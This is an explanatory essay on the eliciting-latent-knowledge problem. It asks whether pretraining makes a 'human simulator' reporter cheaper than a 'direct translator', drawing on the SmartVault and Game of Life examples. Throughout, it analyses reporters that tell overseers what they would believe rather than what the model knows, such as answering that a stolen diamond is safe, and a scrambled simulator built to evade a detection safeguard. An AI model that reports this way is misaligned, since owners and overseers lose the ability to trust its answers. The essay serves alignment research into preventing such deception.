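# Does pretraining make human simulation the cheapest solution for an eliciting-latent-knowledge reporter?

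## What are the two reporters, and why might cost decide between them?

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is an open problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their developers intend. A model that has learned to predict the world may contain information that its users lack. The problem is how to train the model, or a component attached to it, to report that information truthfully when it could fool anyone able to grade its answers. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) named the problem and gave it its standard form in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on alignment theory. ARC's announcement, *ARC's first technical report*, described the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

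A reporter could answer questions in two ways that look identical during training. It could translate what the model has computed into human terms, or it could predict what a human would say. Which one training produces may depend on how hard each is for a neural network to learn and how much computation each takes to run.

### The SmartVault

Christiano and colleagues use a toy scenario in which a building called the SmartVault guards a diamond with a large array of sensors and actuators. The owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot work the actuators well enough to stop a skilled thief, so an AI system works them. Its central component is the *predictor*, a trained model that uses the footage so far to forecast what the camera will show if the vault carries out a given sequence of actions. People judge samples of this forecast footage, and a second model learns to predict their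 judgments. The system searches through many action sequences, and the vault executes the one whose forecast footage scores best.

The search therefore selects for good footage. A plan that keeps the diamond safe scores well, but so does one that swaps it for a convincing fake or leaves the camera showing an undisturbed room while a thief walks out. More cameras would help up to a point, but ARC did not want to rely on them because a capable enough system could defeat those too, leaving the owner in an arms race with the system.

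If the camera will go on showing a diamond only because somebody interfered with it, though, the predictor has to represent the interference in some form to forecast the footage for the right reasons, and that is the latent knowledge. Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of "knowledge" and work from clear cases, in which the question is about something concrete, the answer is plainly wrong, and the model correctly predicts an event's visible effects but answers that the event didn't happen. They leave out puzzles such as a thief who replaces the diamond's atoms one at a time over many years.

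To get at this knowledge, they add a *reporter*, a second output "head" on the predictor that reads its internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" An *evaluator*, a person possibly helped by AI, provides the training labels by answering the same questions from the actions and the footage. Nobody can label the hard cases reliably, so the baseline proposal is to train the reporter on easy ones, in which a weak AI runs the vault, people can follow everything and any tampering is blatant. The hope is that the reporter stays truthful where people can no longer follow. *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* (Christiano, 2021) had already described this approach. Christiano's impression was that many machine-learning researchers who are optimistic about alignment expect some strategy to produce that kind of generalisation.

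### One theft, two reporters

To see what the training might produce, ARC supposes that the predictor reasons with a Bayes net, a graph of variables in which each variable's probabilities depend on the variables that point to it. Some variables are low-level, such as the voltage on a wire, and others are high-level. The predictor fixes the variables for the actions and the first part of the footage, infers the rest, and reads off the second part of the footage. The evaluator also has a Bayes net, but with different variables. It might include one for the diamond's location, with values like "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor may have no such variable, only one for each point in space that records what is there.

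Suppose a thief rigs the camera to show a quiet room and then takes the diamond. After inference, the predictor's state places diamond at some points inside the thief's bag and air above the pedestal. It also includes a false signal in the camera cable and a predicted video that shows a diamond.

The *direct translator* reads the location variables. It goes through the points, finds those that contain diamond, checks which human option they fall under, sets the human variable to "inside a robber's pack", and answers "No". It doesn't need the forecast video.

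The *human simulator* reads only the first part of the footage, the action sequence and the forecast video, and makes the inferences the evaluator would make from them. The picture clearly shows the diamond on its pedestal, with nobody coming in, and the long list of actuator commands means nothing to a person. The simulator therefore answers "Yes", without using anything the predictor had inferred about the thief.

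A formula in Christiano's *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* makes the difference compact. An idealised human who sees observations *ω* answers a question *q* with

HumanAnswer(*q*, *ω*) = Answer(*q*, P(*s* | O(*s*) = *ω*)).

Here *s* ranges over the ways the world could be, as the human conceives of it, and O(*s*) is what one would observe in each. The conditional probability is what the human believes after seeing *ω*, and Answer turns beliefs into words. The human simulator computes this expression with the forecast footage as *ω*. In the same notation, the direct translator computes Answer(*q*, T(*z*)), where *z* is the predictor's internal state and T translates it into a distribution over *s*. Both can use the same Answer function and differ only in where the beliefs come from. Christiano and colleagues say they have no precise way to specify T in general, though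 it is obvious enough in simple examples like the diamond's position.

### Equal loss

Training adjusts the reporter to lower its *loss*, which measures how far its answers are from the labels. In case *x*, the evaluator concludes *h*(*x*), which is also the label, and the predictor represents the truth as *t*(*x*). The human simulator outputs *h*(*x*), so its loss is zero whatever the evaluator concludes. The direct translator outputs *t*(*x*), so its loss is also zero as long as *h*(*x*) = *t*(*x*) on every training case, and the developers chose easy cases to make that true.

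| Case | In the training set? | Evaluator concludes | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The vault stops the thief | Yes | "Yes, it is there" | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| The thief takes the diamond in plain view | Yes | "No" | "No" | "No" |
| The thief hangs an obvious photograph before the lens, then takes the diamond | Yes | "No" | "No" | "No" |
| The thief rigs the camera undetectably, then takes the diamond | No | "Yes, it is there" | "No" | "Yes" |

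More data of the same sort adds rows on which the two reporters agree. They disagree on the last row, but an evaluator would label such a case "Yes", which would favour the simulator. Mistaken labels in general favour the simulator, because it reproduces the mistake while the translator is penalised for answering correctly. Christiano and colleagues set labelling errors aside because the two reporters still tie when the labels are perfect.

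*Inductive bias* breaks the tie. It is whatever makes a learning method prefer one solution over another when both fit the training data equally well. Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which changes their parameters in small steps that reduce the loss, and ARC does not think it obvious which reporter this procedure would find. Developers can also add a bias deliberately by giving some property of the reporter a penalty, R. Training then minimises loss + λR, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Both reporters have zero loss, so the one with the smaller R has the lower total, however small the difference.

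If R, or the bias already present in gradient descent, favours solutions that take few bits to specify or little time to run, training will select the reporter that needs less of whichever is favoured. The translator needs something like a dictionary from the predictor's variables to human ones, while the simulator needs a working model of how people reason. The scenario doesn't determine which of these takes more bits or time.

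### A game with one losing condition

ARC studies such questions as a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training strategy. The breaker describes a test case, including how the predictor works inside and how the humans answer questions. The builder says what reporter the strategy should produce in that case, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that training could produce instead. The builder may then ask for details and try to show that the breaker's scenario is inconsistent. If the scenario is consistent, the strategy fails.

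One round shows how the labels can stop distinguishing the two reporters. The builder has a trusted person operate the vault and try to fool other people, and takes the labels from the operator. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses. The operator thinks of a few and exploits number 9, while an observer who thought of different ones notices nothing. A reporter that simulates the observer now gets the case wrong. The breaker replies with a more thorough simulator, which checks all hundred weaknesses, as a tireless human might, and matches the operator's labels. That reporter still fails once the vault's AI exploits something that no human model contains, such as an effect in transistors that corrupts memory under innocuous-looking conditions. After further rounds, with AI assistants helping the humans, Christiano and colleagues concluded that better data would not be enough in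 the worst case and that they also needed a suitable inductive bias.

The standard is strict because they fear that a method that works on human-level systems could fail soon afterwards, with little warning. Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that any strategy for ELK could meet it. A breaker who says "simulation could be cheaper" therefore needs only one coherent predictor for which that is true, regardless of how often real training would produce one. Christiano makes this point in *My research methodology* about a closely related case, where an AI plans its way to faked camera footage. He thinks the failure is fairly likely eventually but far from certain, and he counts it against the algorithm because it contradicts nothing he knows about the world.

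Christiano describes a story in which an AI predicts everything by simulating atoms. It turned out to be impossible as told, since the computer running the simulation would have had to be inside it, so he rebuilt the story around a coarser but still alien model. The game therefore puts some limits on which stories count, but a strategy can lose and still work on every network that anyone ever trains. ARC itself calls it plausible at first sight that the baseline would yield the direct translator, because the predictor has to understand the situation anyway.

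### Reporters that reason for themselves

The thorough simulator in the operator round no longer imitates any actual person. Christiano and colleagues still call it a human simulator "for ease", which has caused some confusion. *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve*, a LessWrong forum post, objects that the name suggests a reporter that wants to look good to people. The post says the problem is structural, because the reporter works out its own answer from the predictor's inputs instead of looking it up in the predictor. Reasoning like a human is one way to work out an answer, and many other ways also fit every question a human can answer.

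A reporter can also read the predictor's internal state and still be a bad reporter. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, which assesses proposals from a public contest, describes a bad reporter that uses the state as a random seed to pick one of the possible worlds that would fit the footage. This reporter depends on the predictor's state without translating any of it.

This sets a stricter condition for the direct translator. It has to be cheaper than every reporter in this wider class, and the cheapest of them costs no more than simulating an evaluator, and possibly less.

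### From camera footage to text

The 2021 predictor learned from video. A large language model first learns to predict large amounts of mostly human-written text (*pretraining*), then trains further on a smaller, more specific dataset (*fine-tuning*). For a language model, the reporter may be the fine-tuned model itself or a small component that reads the model's internal activations.

Researchers have since applied ELK to such models. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues start from the same worry, that a model trained to imitate humans may repeat their errors, and one trained on human ratings may make errors the raters cannot detect. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) defines the aim as finding patterns in a network's activations that robustly track the true state of the world, even when the network's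 output is untrustworthy. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained a model to give hints about a secret word that appears nowhere in its training data or prompt, then tried to extract the word. The tie in training loss also applies to language models. According to *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, training a language model on a flawless list of answers does not favor giving the truth over giving what the questioner believes is true.

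The comparison may change for a model pretrained on text. In the SmartVault analysis, the simulator's main burden is supplying its own account of how people reason. Such a model has spent most of its training predicting what people write, so its weights may already contain part of that account. Before the ELK report appeared, Christiano had warned that a system that already predicts humans can reuse that machinery, while translation into natural language may require new machinery. The ELK report put reuse in an appendix because, on its analysis, training could favor the simulator even without it. But human text is also full of the human concepts that the translator has to map the model's knowledge onto, so pretraining could reduce the work for both reporters.

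## Which reporter is cheaper when nothing is shared?

If a predictor has no ready-made model of how people think, a human simulator attached to it must supply that model itself. A direct translator still reads the predictor's internal state, but it has to find the human concepts there on its own. Most of the analysis by Christiano and colleagues assumes this kind of predictor. They tried several measures of the resources a reporter needs, hoping to find one by which the translator always needs less. For each measure, they could describe a predictor for which the simulator might need less instead.

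### Two measures of cost

A reporter's *description length* is the number of bits it takes to write the reporter down. Its *running time* is the number of computing steps it takes to answer a question. The reporter only has to be written down once, but it has to run for every question. A reporter can do well on one measure and badly on the other. For example, a giant table of stored answers is long but quick, while a program that searches through every possibility is short but slow.

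No general method can compute a reporter's shortest description, so training needs a proxy for its length. The pseudocode in the ELK report uses the sum of the squares of the reporter's parameters, though Christiano and colleagues doubt that this is the most realistic choice. They also mention early stopping, which ends training before the network has fitted the data as closely as it could, and weight decay, which shrinks the parameters a little at each step. For running time, the pseudocode times the reporter. In practice, a developer would calculate the time from the network's architecture and input, which gives a quantity that gradient descent can use. The parameters would also have to control how long the reporter runs, or the penalty would have no effect.

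Whichever cost *C* the developer chooses takes the place of R in loss + λR, the total that training minimises. With L for the loss, D for the direct translator and H for the human simulator, the difference between their totals is

total(D) − total(H) = [L(D) − L(H)] + λ[C(D) − C(H)].

With flawless labels the first bracket is zero, so the cheaper reporter has the lower total. If mistaken labels add *e* to the translator's loss, the translator has to be cheaper by more than *e*/λ to have the lower total. The pseudocode sets λ at 0.1, so an extra loss of 5 would cancel a cost advantage of 50. The comparison below assumes flawless labels and does not settle whether ordinary fine-tuning minimises anything like this total.

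### What each reporter has to spell out

The translator seems at first to have the shorter description. The simulator has to specify the human's entire model of the world, a procedure for doing inference in it, and a way to extract the observations from the predictor. The translator only has to specify how each human concept is represented in the predictor's variables. That includes what counts as a diamond or a pedestal, but not everything a person believes about how diamonds, thieves and cameras affect one another.

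The formulas for both reporters end with the same Answer function, so its length cancels from the comparison. If |X| stands for the number of bits needed to specify X, the translator is shorter when

|T| < |P| + |O| + |inference|.

As before, T is the translation, P the human's model of the world, and O the link from events to observations.

A developer can favor the translator further by training the reporter to answer a narrower range of questions. Christiano and colleagues consider training a separate reporter for one kind of question, such as which locations contain diamonds, or even for a single fixed question. The translator then has to cover only a few concepts, but the simulator stays almost as large, because a person draws on their whole picture of the world to judge whether a diamond is where it seems to be. Even one trustworthy narrow reporter would be useful, since developers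 could require a general reporter to agree with it.

But the left side of the inequality changes with the predictor, while the right side depends only on the human. Suppose the question is how many people are in a room. If the predictor represents rigid bodies, the translator has to specify which arrangements of bodies count as a person. If it represents molecules, the translator also has to specify which molecules make up a body, and the definitions may get longer again for atoms and for fields. Christiano and colleagues see no obvious upper bound on this growth, and if it goes far enough, the translator becomes the longer reporter even for one narrow kind of question. They admit that the example isn't very realistic and that the growth would eventually stop, since the physical world has finite complexity.

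*Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life*, an earlier write-up, gives the simulator a larger advantage. It came out of a week's work with Christiano and is now marked as made obsolete by the ELK report. It argues that any reporter needs the human's world model, because people phrase their questions in terms of that model. Both reporters must therefore include P and O. The simulator needs only a few more bits to connect the pieces, while the translator must also include T.

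Which accounting is right depends partly on the questions the reporter must answer. Answering "Is the diamond on the pedestal?" takes two or three concepts and no theory of how thieves behave. A reporter that must answer anything a person might ask needs far more of the human's vocabulary. Even then, it could often use the predictor's inferences and translate only the results, so it wouldn't obviously need all of P.

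### Predictors with unfamiliar concepts

T is long when there is an *ontology mismatch*, meaning that the predictor represents the world using different concepts than people do. The usual picture is a change in physics, where people think in terms of rigid bodies while the predictor models atoms, or people use today's particle physics while the predictor models vibrating strings. Christiano and colleagues find this picture useful for examples but don't think it very likely. If it did happen, they would expect the translation to be relatively easy to pick out, and ordinary science might do well at explaining how the new structures make up the old ones.

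A predictor could also work at a higher level than people do. It might make long-range forecasts from alien principles about how ideas spread through societies, without representing what any individual believes or wants. Answering a question about one person's beliefs would then require translating those principles into claims about individuals. The predictor could still forecast what that person will say, and the simulator needs only those forecasts.

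Christiano and colleagues worry most about a mismatch too messy to describe as higher or lower. A predictor's rules of thumb might be tangled up with its beliefs about particular things, or it might reason from a web of correlations with no hierarchy a person would recognise. Their example was the large language models of 2021, in which researchers could identify some internal structures but not most. They tentatively conjectured that at least some of the models' processing might have no short explanation and might become harder to follow as the models improved. They also considered it possible that such models mostly use human concepts that researchers hadn't yet located, in which case |T| would be modest.

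### Running time

The translator also starts with an advantage in computation time. The simulator has to run inference through the human's whole Bayes net to answer even one simple question, while the translator looks up the answer in what the predictor has already computed. A developer could therefore favour the translator by penalising computation or putting a hard limit on it.

Looking something up can also be slow. If the predictor has 10¹³ variables, the translator may have to read a great many of them to answer almost any question, which takes a long time even if each step is fast. If the simulator's time were constant, a big enough predictor would make the translator slower than the simulator, just as it could make the translator longer.

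The simulator's computation time may not be constant, however. The thorough simulator that survived the operator round of ARC's game makes the best inferences it can from what a person would see, and better inference takes more computation. The translator can reuse the hard inference the predictor did to forecast the footage, while the simulator has to start again from the observations. As predictors grow, the translator may save more computation this way, which could give it a lasting advantage.

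The computation the translator saves only matters if the training questions require difficult inference. People can answer these questions confidently, and a simulator may get all of them right with quick, shallow reasoning. Some inference problems are too hard for any simulator, but the predictor may not be able to solve them either. For example, if the camera films a page of encrypted text, working out the original message could take more computation than anyone has. The predictor can't read the page, so the translator has nothing to look up and no advantage over the simulator.

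A dataset that favoured the translator would need questions that are hard to answer from the footage but that the predictor has already solved, and somebody would have to label them correctly. The simulator would also need to have no other way to save as much time. Christiano and colleagues couldn't rule out such a dataset, and they found this counterexample much more hopeful than earlier ones. They would also accept a reporter that wasn't fully honest. If translation saved enough time that the best reporter used it somewhere inside, even if it sometimes gave other answers, they thought the hardest part of the problem might be solved, because the network would at least contain the translator.

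### The Game of Life

The ELK report compares the resources each reporter needs in a world small enough to specify completely. John Conway's Game of Life is a grid of cells, each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three, and all other cells die or stay dead. The predictor has learned these rules. It begins with a probability for each possible history of the grid, discards the histories that conflict with the sensor readings, and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one.

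People in this world see only the total number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000, and they explain the totals with a short list of objects. An object of type D has five live cells and drifts diagonally. One of type E has thirteen and moves horizontally or vertically at twice the speed. People call anything too confusing to identify "active" or "stable", and they have learned that an active region emits a D on about 2% of steps. All questions have the form "What is the probability that this location contains this object at this time?"

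Write *c* for a history of cells and *p*(*c*) for the probability the predictor gives it. The direct translator looks up the exact pattern of cells that makes up the object and adds up the probability of every history that contains it:

Σ*c* *p*(*c*) × [*c* contains the pattern at that place and time].

The bracket equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if it's false. The human simulator reduces each history to the totals a person would see, obs(*c*), and works out which histories of objects, *h*, the person would infer from them:

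Σ*c* *p*(*c*) Σ*h* P(*h* | obs(*c*)) × [*h* contains the object at that place and time].

The translator and the simulator give different answers when the wrong cells produce the right totals. In *Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life*, people guard an important region with thick walls of still life, which are stable patterns. An adversary then converts part of a wall into "soup", a churning mass of cells that regulates itself so that the totals never change. The translator reports the soup, but the simulator uses only the totals, so it reports an intact wall.

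Christiano and colleagues assume that most of the steps, including extracting the totals and checking a location, have short descriptions. The two exceptions are the translator's dictionary of cell patterns and the simulator's account of how people think objects behave. The dictionary has to contain every cell of every pattern, so its length grows in proportion to the size of the objects. The simulator's account grows more slowly than the number of cells. A spaceship a hundred times larger may need a somewhat longer description, but "moves diagonally" still covers most of its behaviour.

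Suppose that translating an object of *n* cells takes *n* bits and the human's account of its behaviour takes 1,000 + 10√*n* bits. The shapes of the two curves come from the ELK report, but the numbers are invented.

| Cells in the object | Direct translator (bits) | Human simulator (bits) | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 1,100 | Translator |
| 1,370 | 1,370 | about 1,370 | Neither |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 | Simulator |

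The curves cross where *n* = 1,000 + 10√*n*, which gives √*n* ≈ 37 and *n* ≈ 1,370. If people are more complicated, the curves still cross, but at a larger *n*. With a fixed term of a million bits instead of a thousand, the simulator starts to take fewer bits at about 1.01 million cells. Training a reporter on a single type of object removes the other patterns from the dictionary, but the remaining pattern still grows with *n*.

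The result depends on large patterns having no shorter description. If a large object is made of many copies of a small one, the dictionary can store the small one and a rule for arranging the copies. If this reduced the translator to 5√*n* bits, the simulator would never need fewer bits than the translator. Christiano and colleagues claim only that the simulator could need fewer bits for large enough objects, which is all the breaker needs.

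They treat running time the same way. The translator has to match every cell in the pattern, so its time is proportional to *n*. The simulator has to check which histories of objects fit the totals, and its time grows more slowly than *n*, assuming the totals become coarser as the objects grow. If people kept blocks the same size, larger objects would cover more blocks, and the number of totals to check would grow roughly in proportion to the number of cells.

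The size of the gap matters as well as its direction. In the table's last row, the simulator could add nearly 8,000 bits to get past a safeguard and still keep its advantage over the translator. The Alignment Research Center used this point against contest entries that tried to recognise a simulator by how easily another model could adapt it to predict people. A simulator with deliberately scrambled code would resist adaptation, and if simulation is much simpler and faster than translation, the scrambled version would still be simpler and faster than the translator.

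### Charging for late information

The remaining proposal in this family penalizes the reporter more the later the predictor computes the information it reads. A simulator needs the forecast footage, which the predictor computes last, but a translator should be able to use variables computed on the way to the footage, such as the ones for the diamond itself.

Christiano and colleagues would let the reporter choose which of the predictor's activations to read, then penalize it for all the computation the predictor needed to produce them. This resembles attaching a reporter to every layer of a network and preferring those on earlier layers. The penalty must also include the reporter's own computation. Otherwise the reporter could minimize its penalty by reading only the raw inputs and redoing all of the predictor's work itself.

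Suppose a thief puts a fake screen in front of the camera and takes the diamond in minute five of an hour-long forecast, and the screen tears in minute fifty. If the predictor simulates events in order, the translator can answer "No" once the predictor reaches minute five. The simulator's answer depends on whether the viewer will notice anything, so it must wait until at least minute fifty. The penalty would favour the translator by a wide margin.

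But sometimes the viewer's belief is settled before the facts are. A more careful thief might rig the camera in minute five so that it will always show the diamond in place, and steal the diamond later only if nobody can find out. At minute five it's already certain that the viewer won't believe in a theft, even though it's still uncertain whether there will be one.

A reporter under this penalty does better if it checks, while the predictor is running, whether it can already answer. An honest reporter would say "Yes" only once it had good reason to think the diamond will be there. A bad reporter could also stop and say "Yes" once it had good reason to think the viewer will believe the diamond is there. The viewer's belief is correct in the training cases, so this extra stopping rule doesn't increase the loss, and if it ever saves computation, it lowers the penalty. The bad reporter would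 then tell the vault's owner in minute five that the diamond is safe.

This counterexample requires more specific conditions than just a large predictor. In replies to forum questions, Christiano thought it plausible that penalising complexity could make matters worse when the predictor's concepts are unfamiliar. He thought this somewhat less plausible for penalising computation time. He was less worried about the downstream penalty, because he found it hard to see how translating the predictor's state could come later than generating the observations and then interpreting them.

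Contest entrants proposed several variations. Some would penalize the number of activations the reporter reads instead of how late they appear. The Alignment Research Center answered with almost the same counterexample, since it may sometimes take fewer activations to tell what a person will believe than what is true. Another idea was to fix a small set of activations for each question in advance. That fails if the predictor keeps a running list of claims in an internal language and stores each one wherever there is room, because nobody can say beforehand where the fact about the diamond will be.

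Others suggested training many reporters, each shown a random selection of activations, in the hope that some would get enough activations to translate but too few to simulate. This backfires if simulation needs far fewer activations than translation. Suppose simulation needs 10 and translation needs 1,000, and the developer drops each activation independently, often enough to block simulation half the time. The chance that all 1,000 activations needed for translation survive is then (1/2)¹⁰⁰, or less than one in 10³⁰.

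### Is there a ceiling on the translator's length?

All of these counterexamples allow the translator to grow with the predictor. If it could grow without limit, ELK would look hopeless, because training can search only up to some level of complexity and the translator might always lie beyond it. In another forum discussion, Christiano replied that he expects the translator to get longer as predictors get larger, but not to outgrow them. The report informally defines a model as knowing something if the model's behaviour depends on it in a way that lowers its loss. On that definition, he argued, there is some hope that the reporter need be no more complex than the part of the predictor that uses the knowledge to lower its loss, plus a term that depends only on the human's model. Learning the predictor and the translator together might then be not much harder than learning the predictor alone.

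This would keep translation feasible without making it simpler than human simulation. Christiano's example was a reporter with 0.1% of the predictor's complexity, which still grows without limit as the predictor does. If the predictor takes 10¹³ bits to describe, that reporter takes 10¹⁰ bits. With a human model of 10⁹ bits, the simulator would be about ten times shorter.

The bound also covers only knowledge in this narrow sense. Once the predictor has computed that a screen will hide the pedestal, what happens behind the screen may no longer affect the footage. If so, the predictor doesn't have to track it, and the argument sets no limit on what a reporter would need to work it out.

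The rules of the Game of Life fit in a sentence, while a pattern may take 10,000 bits to describe. This need not contradict Christiano's bound, because the predictor also needs a prior over starting grids and may have stored the pattern there, in which case the reporter can refer to it. If the pattern arises from the rules instead, a short program could still find it by trying arrangements of cells until one behaves as people say the object behaves. That program is about as long as the rules plus the human's description, which fits the bound. But a search over arrangements of 10,000 cells could take 2^10,000 steps. Leonid Levin's complexity measure adds the logarithm of the running time to the program's length, so it would add back the 10,000 bits that the search saved. The search might also return a fake, such as the self-regulating soup that looks like a wall, unless the program used more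 bits to exclude it.

*[ASoT] Some thoughts on human abstractions* recounts a related argument by Collin Burns for a short translator. It starts from a hypothetical list of correct yes-or-no answers to questions beyond present human ability, such as whether the Riemann hypothesis is true. Nobody has this list, but if it would be enough to distinguish what a given model represents as true from what the model expects people to believe, then specifying the choice takes at most one bit per answer. Each answer can at best halve the remaining candidates, so fifty well-chosen answers could single out one in about 10¹⁵. This bounds the information needed to identify the reporter, but not the work of finding it. The same reporter could be very large when written out as neural network weights, which is the form in which gradient descent has to find it.

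## How much does a ready-made model of humans save the simulator?

Most useful predictors have to predict people. The SmartVault's predictor, for instance, can't forecast the camera footage without forecasting what thieves and guards will do. A human simulator attached to such a predictor can use the predictor's model of people instead of needing its own. The relevant measure is therefore how much a reporter has to specify beyond what the weights already supply.

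### Bits beyond the weights

Write K(*R*) for the length of the shortest program that implements a reporter *R*. Write K(*R* | *M*) for the length of the shortest such program when it can read the predictor's weights *M* for free. This second quantity is the reporter's *conditional description length*. Specifying the predictor and the reporter together takes about

K(*M*, *R*) ≈ K(*M*) + K(*R* | *M*)

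bits. Both reporters attach to the same predictor, so K(*M*) cancels, and the comparison is between K(D | *M*) for the direct translator and K(H | *M*) for the human simulator.

Access to the pretrained weights can shorten the descriptions of the simulator and the translator, but it can't make them noticeably longer, because a program can ignore the weights. The reduction, K(*R*) − K(*R* | *M*), measures how much information the weights contain about the reporter. It is large for the simulator if the predictor models people well. The translator's description may also get shorter, but that has to be worked out separately.

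K is an idealisation, because gradient descent doesn't search for the shortest program. The weights might contain a model of people in such a tangled form that a short program could extract it only after an enormous computation. K(H | *M*) would then be small, but fine-tuning couldn't easily make use of the model of people. The argument for reuse depends on a reporter being able to use that model more or less as it stands.

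### What the simulator still has to specify

A reporter that reuses an existing model of people still has to select the evaluator as the person to simulate, give the model what the evaluator sees, and output the resulting answer.

A predictor that models people models many of them, but the labels come from one person or a small team, so the reporter has to specify whom to simulate. If the predictor kept a numbered list of a billion people, naming one would take 30 bits, since 2³⁰ is slightly more than a billion. It probably keeps no such list, so the reporter has to describe the evaluator instead, perhaps as a careful adult who has read the labelling instructions. Describing any way the evaluator differs from the people the predictor already models takes extra bits. For a language model, the number of extra bits depends on how well its model of writers fits the people who grade its answers.

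The predictor normally uses its model of people to forecast what they do in their own circumstances. A guard standing in the vault, for example, would see the empty pedestal. The evaluator sees only the footage and the list of actions, so the simulator has to give the model those and leave out everything else the predictor has inferred. If the input includes inferred facts about the room, the answer is closer to what a fully informed person would say, and the reporter starts to behave like a translator.

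Producing the output is the easy part when the answer is "Yes" or "No". For longer answers, the reporter has to separate what the evaluator would write from everything else the model of humans predicts about the evaluator.

The kind of reporter also matters. A probe, which is a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations, can only read what the predictor has already computed, so it can't rerun the model of people on different evidence. It can simulate the evaluator with little computation of its own only if the predictor has already computed the evaluator's conclusion, or something close to it, while making its predictions. Fine-tuning the whole model is less restrictive because it can change both the inputs and the outputs of the model of people.

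Prompting gives a rough idea of how short these descriptions can be. Suppose a 200-token prompt describes a grader and asks for that grader's verdict on whatever evidence follows. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each token takes about 15.6 bits to specify, so the prompt takes about 3,100 bits. The evidence doesn't count because it changes with every question. K(H | *M*) is then at most about 3,100 bits, plus a fixed overhead, for a simulator as accurate as the one the prompt produces. If that simulator matches the real evaluator poorly, correcting its mistakes takes more bits. A prompt that asks for the truth gives no similar bound for the translator, because on the hard cases nobody can check whether the model is reporting the truth or predicting what people would say.

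### A worked case

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the human model takes 10⁹ bits, the connections for the evaluator, evidence and answer take another 10⁶ bits, and the translator takes 2 × 10⁸ bits.

If the simulator has to include its own model of humans, it takes 1.001 × 10⁹ bits, about five times as many as the translator, so translation is favored. If it can reuse a human model already in the weights, it takes only 10⁶ bits, 1/200 as many as the translator. The translator would then have to shrink by more than 99.5% to be the shorter of the two.

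Reuse doesn't have to be complete for the order to change. If the weights supply a fraction *s* of the human model, the simulator takes

(1 − *s*) × 10⁹ + 10⁶

bits. This equals the translator's 2 × 10⁸ when *s* = 0.801.

| Share of the human model in the weights | Simulator (bits) | Discount the translator needs to be shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,001 million | None |
| 50% | 501 million | None |
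| 80.1% | 200 million | Anything above 0% |
| 90% | 101 million | More than 49.5% |
| 99% | 11 million | More than 94.5% |
| 100% | 1 million | More than 99.5% |

With these numbers, the translator is still shorter than the human simulator if the predictor already contains half of the human model. If the predictor contains nine tenths of it, the simulator becomes shorter, unless the predictor also shortens the translator by about half.

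If pretraining supplied the same percentage of the human model and of the translator, the translator would still take fewer bits. At 99% for each, the simulator would take 11 million bits and the translator 2 million. With these figures, the simulator takes fewer bits only if pretraining covers a larger share of what it needs than of what the translator needs, so showing that a pretrained model knows a lot about people isn't enough.

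### Strawberries and buttons

The worry that a learner will model its labeller is older than the ELK report. In *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, Yudkowsky (2016) imagined an AI whose task is to put a strawberry on a pedestal. To teach it the concept, one person places objects in front of its webcam, and a second person presses a button on seeing a strawberry on the pedestal. The button press is the end of a causal chain that starts at the strawberry farm and runs through the strawberry, what the second person sees, and what they decide it is. The developers want the AI to learn about the strawberry, but the labels record only whether the second person pressed the button.

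A concept from late in this chain already includes the effects of everything before it. If an object's shape makes the labeller press the button, then "whatever gets the button pressed" covers shape. A concept from early in the chain leaves out later events. In Yudkowsky's example, the labeller slips on a banana peel and accidentally labels a scarf as a strawberry, which a theory of the control room can explain but a theory of strawberries can't. The later concept therefore fits the data better, as long as the AI understands that part of the chain.

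Yudkowsky pointed out that a system might know about strawberries while its developers are testing it and only later understand the labeller's psychology. The concept that fits best would then change after testing had gone well. In terms of description length, K(H | *M*) falls as the predictor gets better at modelling people, even if the evaluator and the questions stay the same.

Yudkowsky's main argument is about how well each concept fits the data, and it depends on labelling mistakes. If every label is correct, the strawberry concept and the button concept fit equally well. Christiano and colleagues treat their bad reporter as essentially the same counterexample, but they focus on how simple the human model is. They read Yudkowsky as more concerned with data quality and with the human overseer's place inside the predictor's model of the world. They also say that by the "best possible"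 prediction he may have meant the simplest or most natural one, which would bring the two arguments closer.

### The intended and instrumental policies

In 2021, some months before the ELK report, Christiano compared what a model would need to follow each of two policies for answering questions. He imagined a model that watches video of the recent past and answers questions about what happens next, such as whether Alice will take the train home. The *intended policy* uses a model of the world and a translation from that model into natural language. The *instrumental policy* uses a similar model of the world to work out how the training data came about, then gives the answer that this process would produce. If someone is going to blackmail Alice without the labellers finding out, only the intended policy reveals it.

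These correspond roughly to the direct translator and the human simulator, but the instrumental policy is a broader category than the human simulator. Christiano used the term for any policy that answers well only because doing so lowers the training loss.

Christiano thought the instrumental policy could be much simpler than the intended one. Both policies contain a model of the world, and a good model includes the people who write the labels. The instrumental policy then only has to locate in that model the answer that ends up in the training set. The intended policy needs many rules to connect the model's concepts to words, and he saw no obvious way to compress them.

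As an illustration, he assigned a trillion bits to the world model, 1,000 to the instrumental policy's answering component and 10,000 to the intended policy's. Both policies use the same world model, so only the 9,000-bit difference affects the choice between them, even though it is less than a hundred-millionth of the total. A learner that halves a solution's prior weight for every extra bit would favour the instrumental policy by a factor of 2⁹⁰⁰⁰.

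The connections can take so few bits here because the labellers live in the world that the predictor models. The predictor already computes what they see and write, so the reporter doesn't have to specify an imaginary evaluator and feed it footage. If the predictor has never modelled the labelling process, the reporter has to construct that situation itself, which takes more bits. Simulation could therefore need very few bits for one labelling setup and more for another, even with the same predictor.

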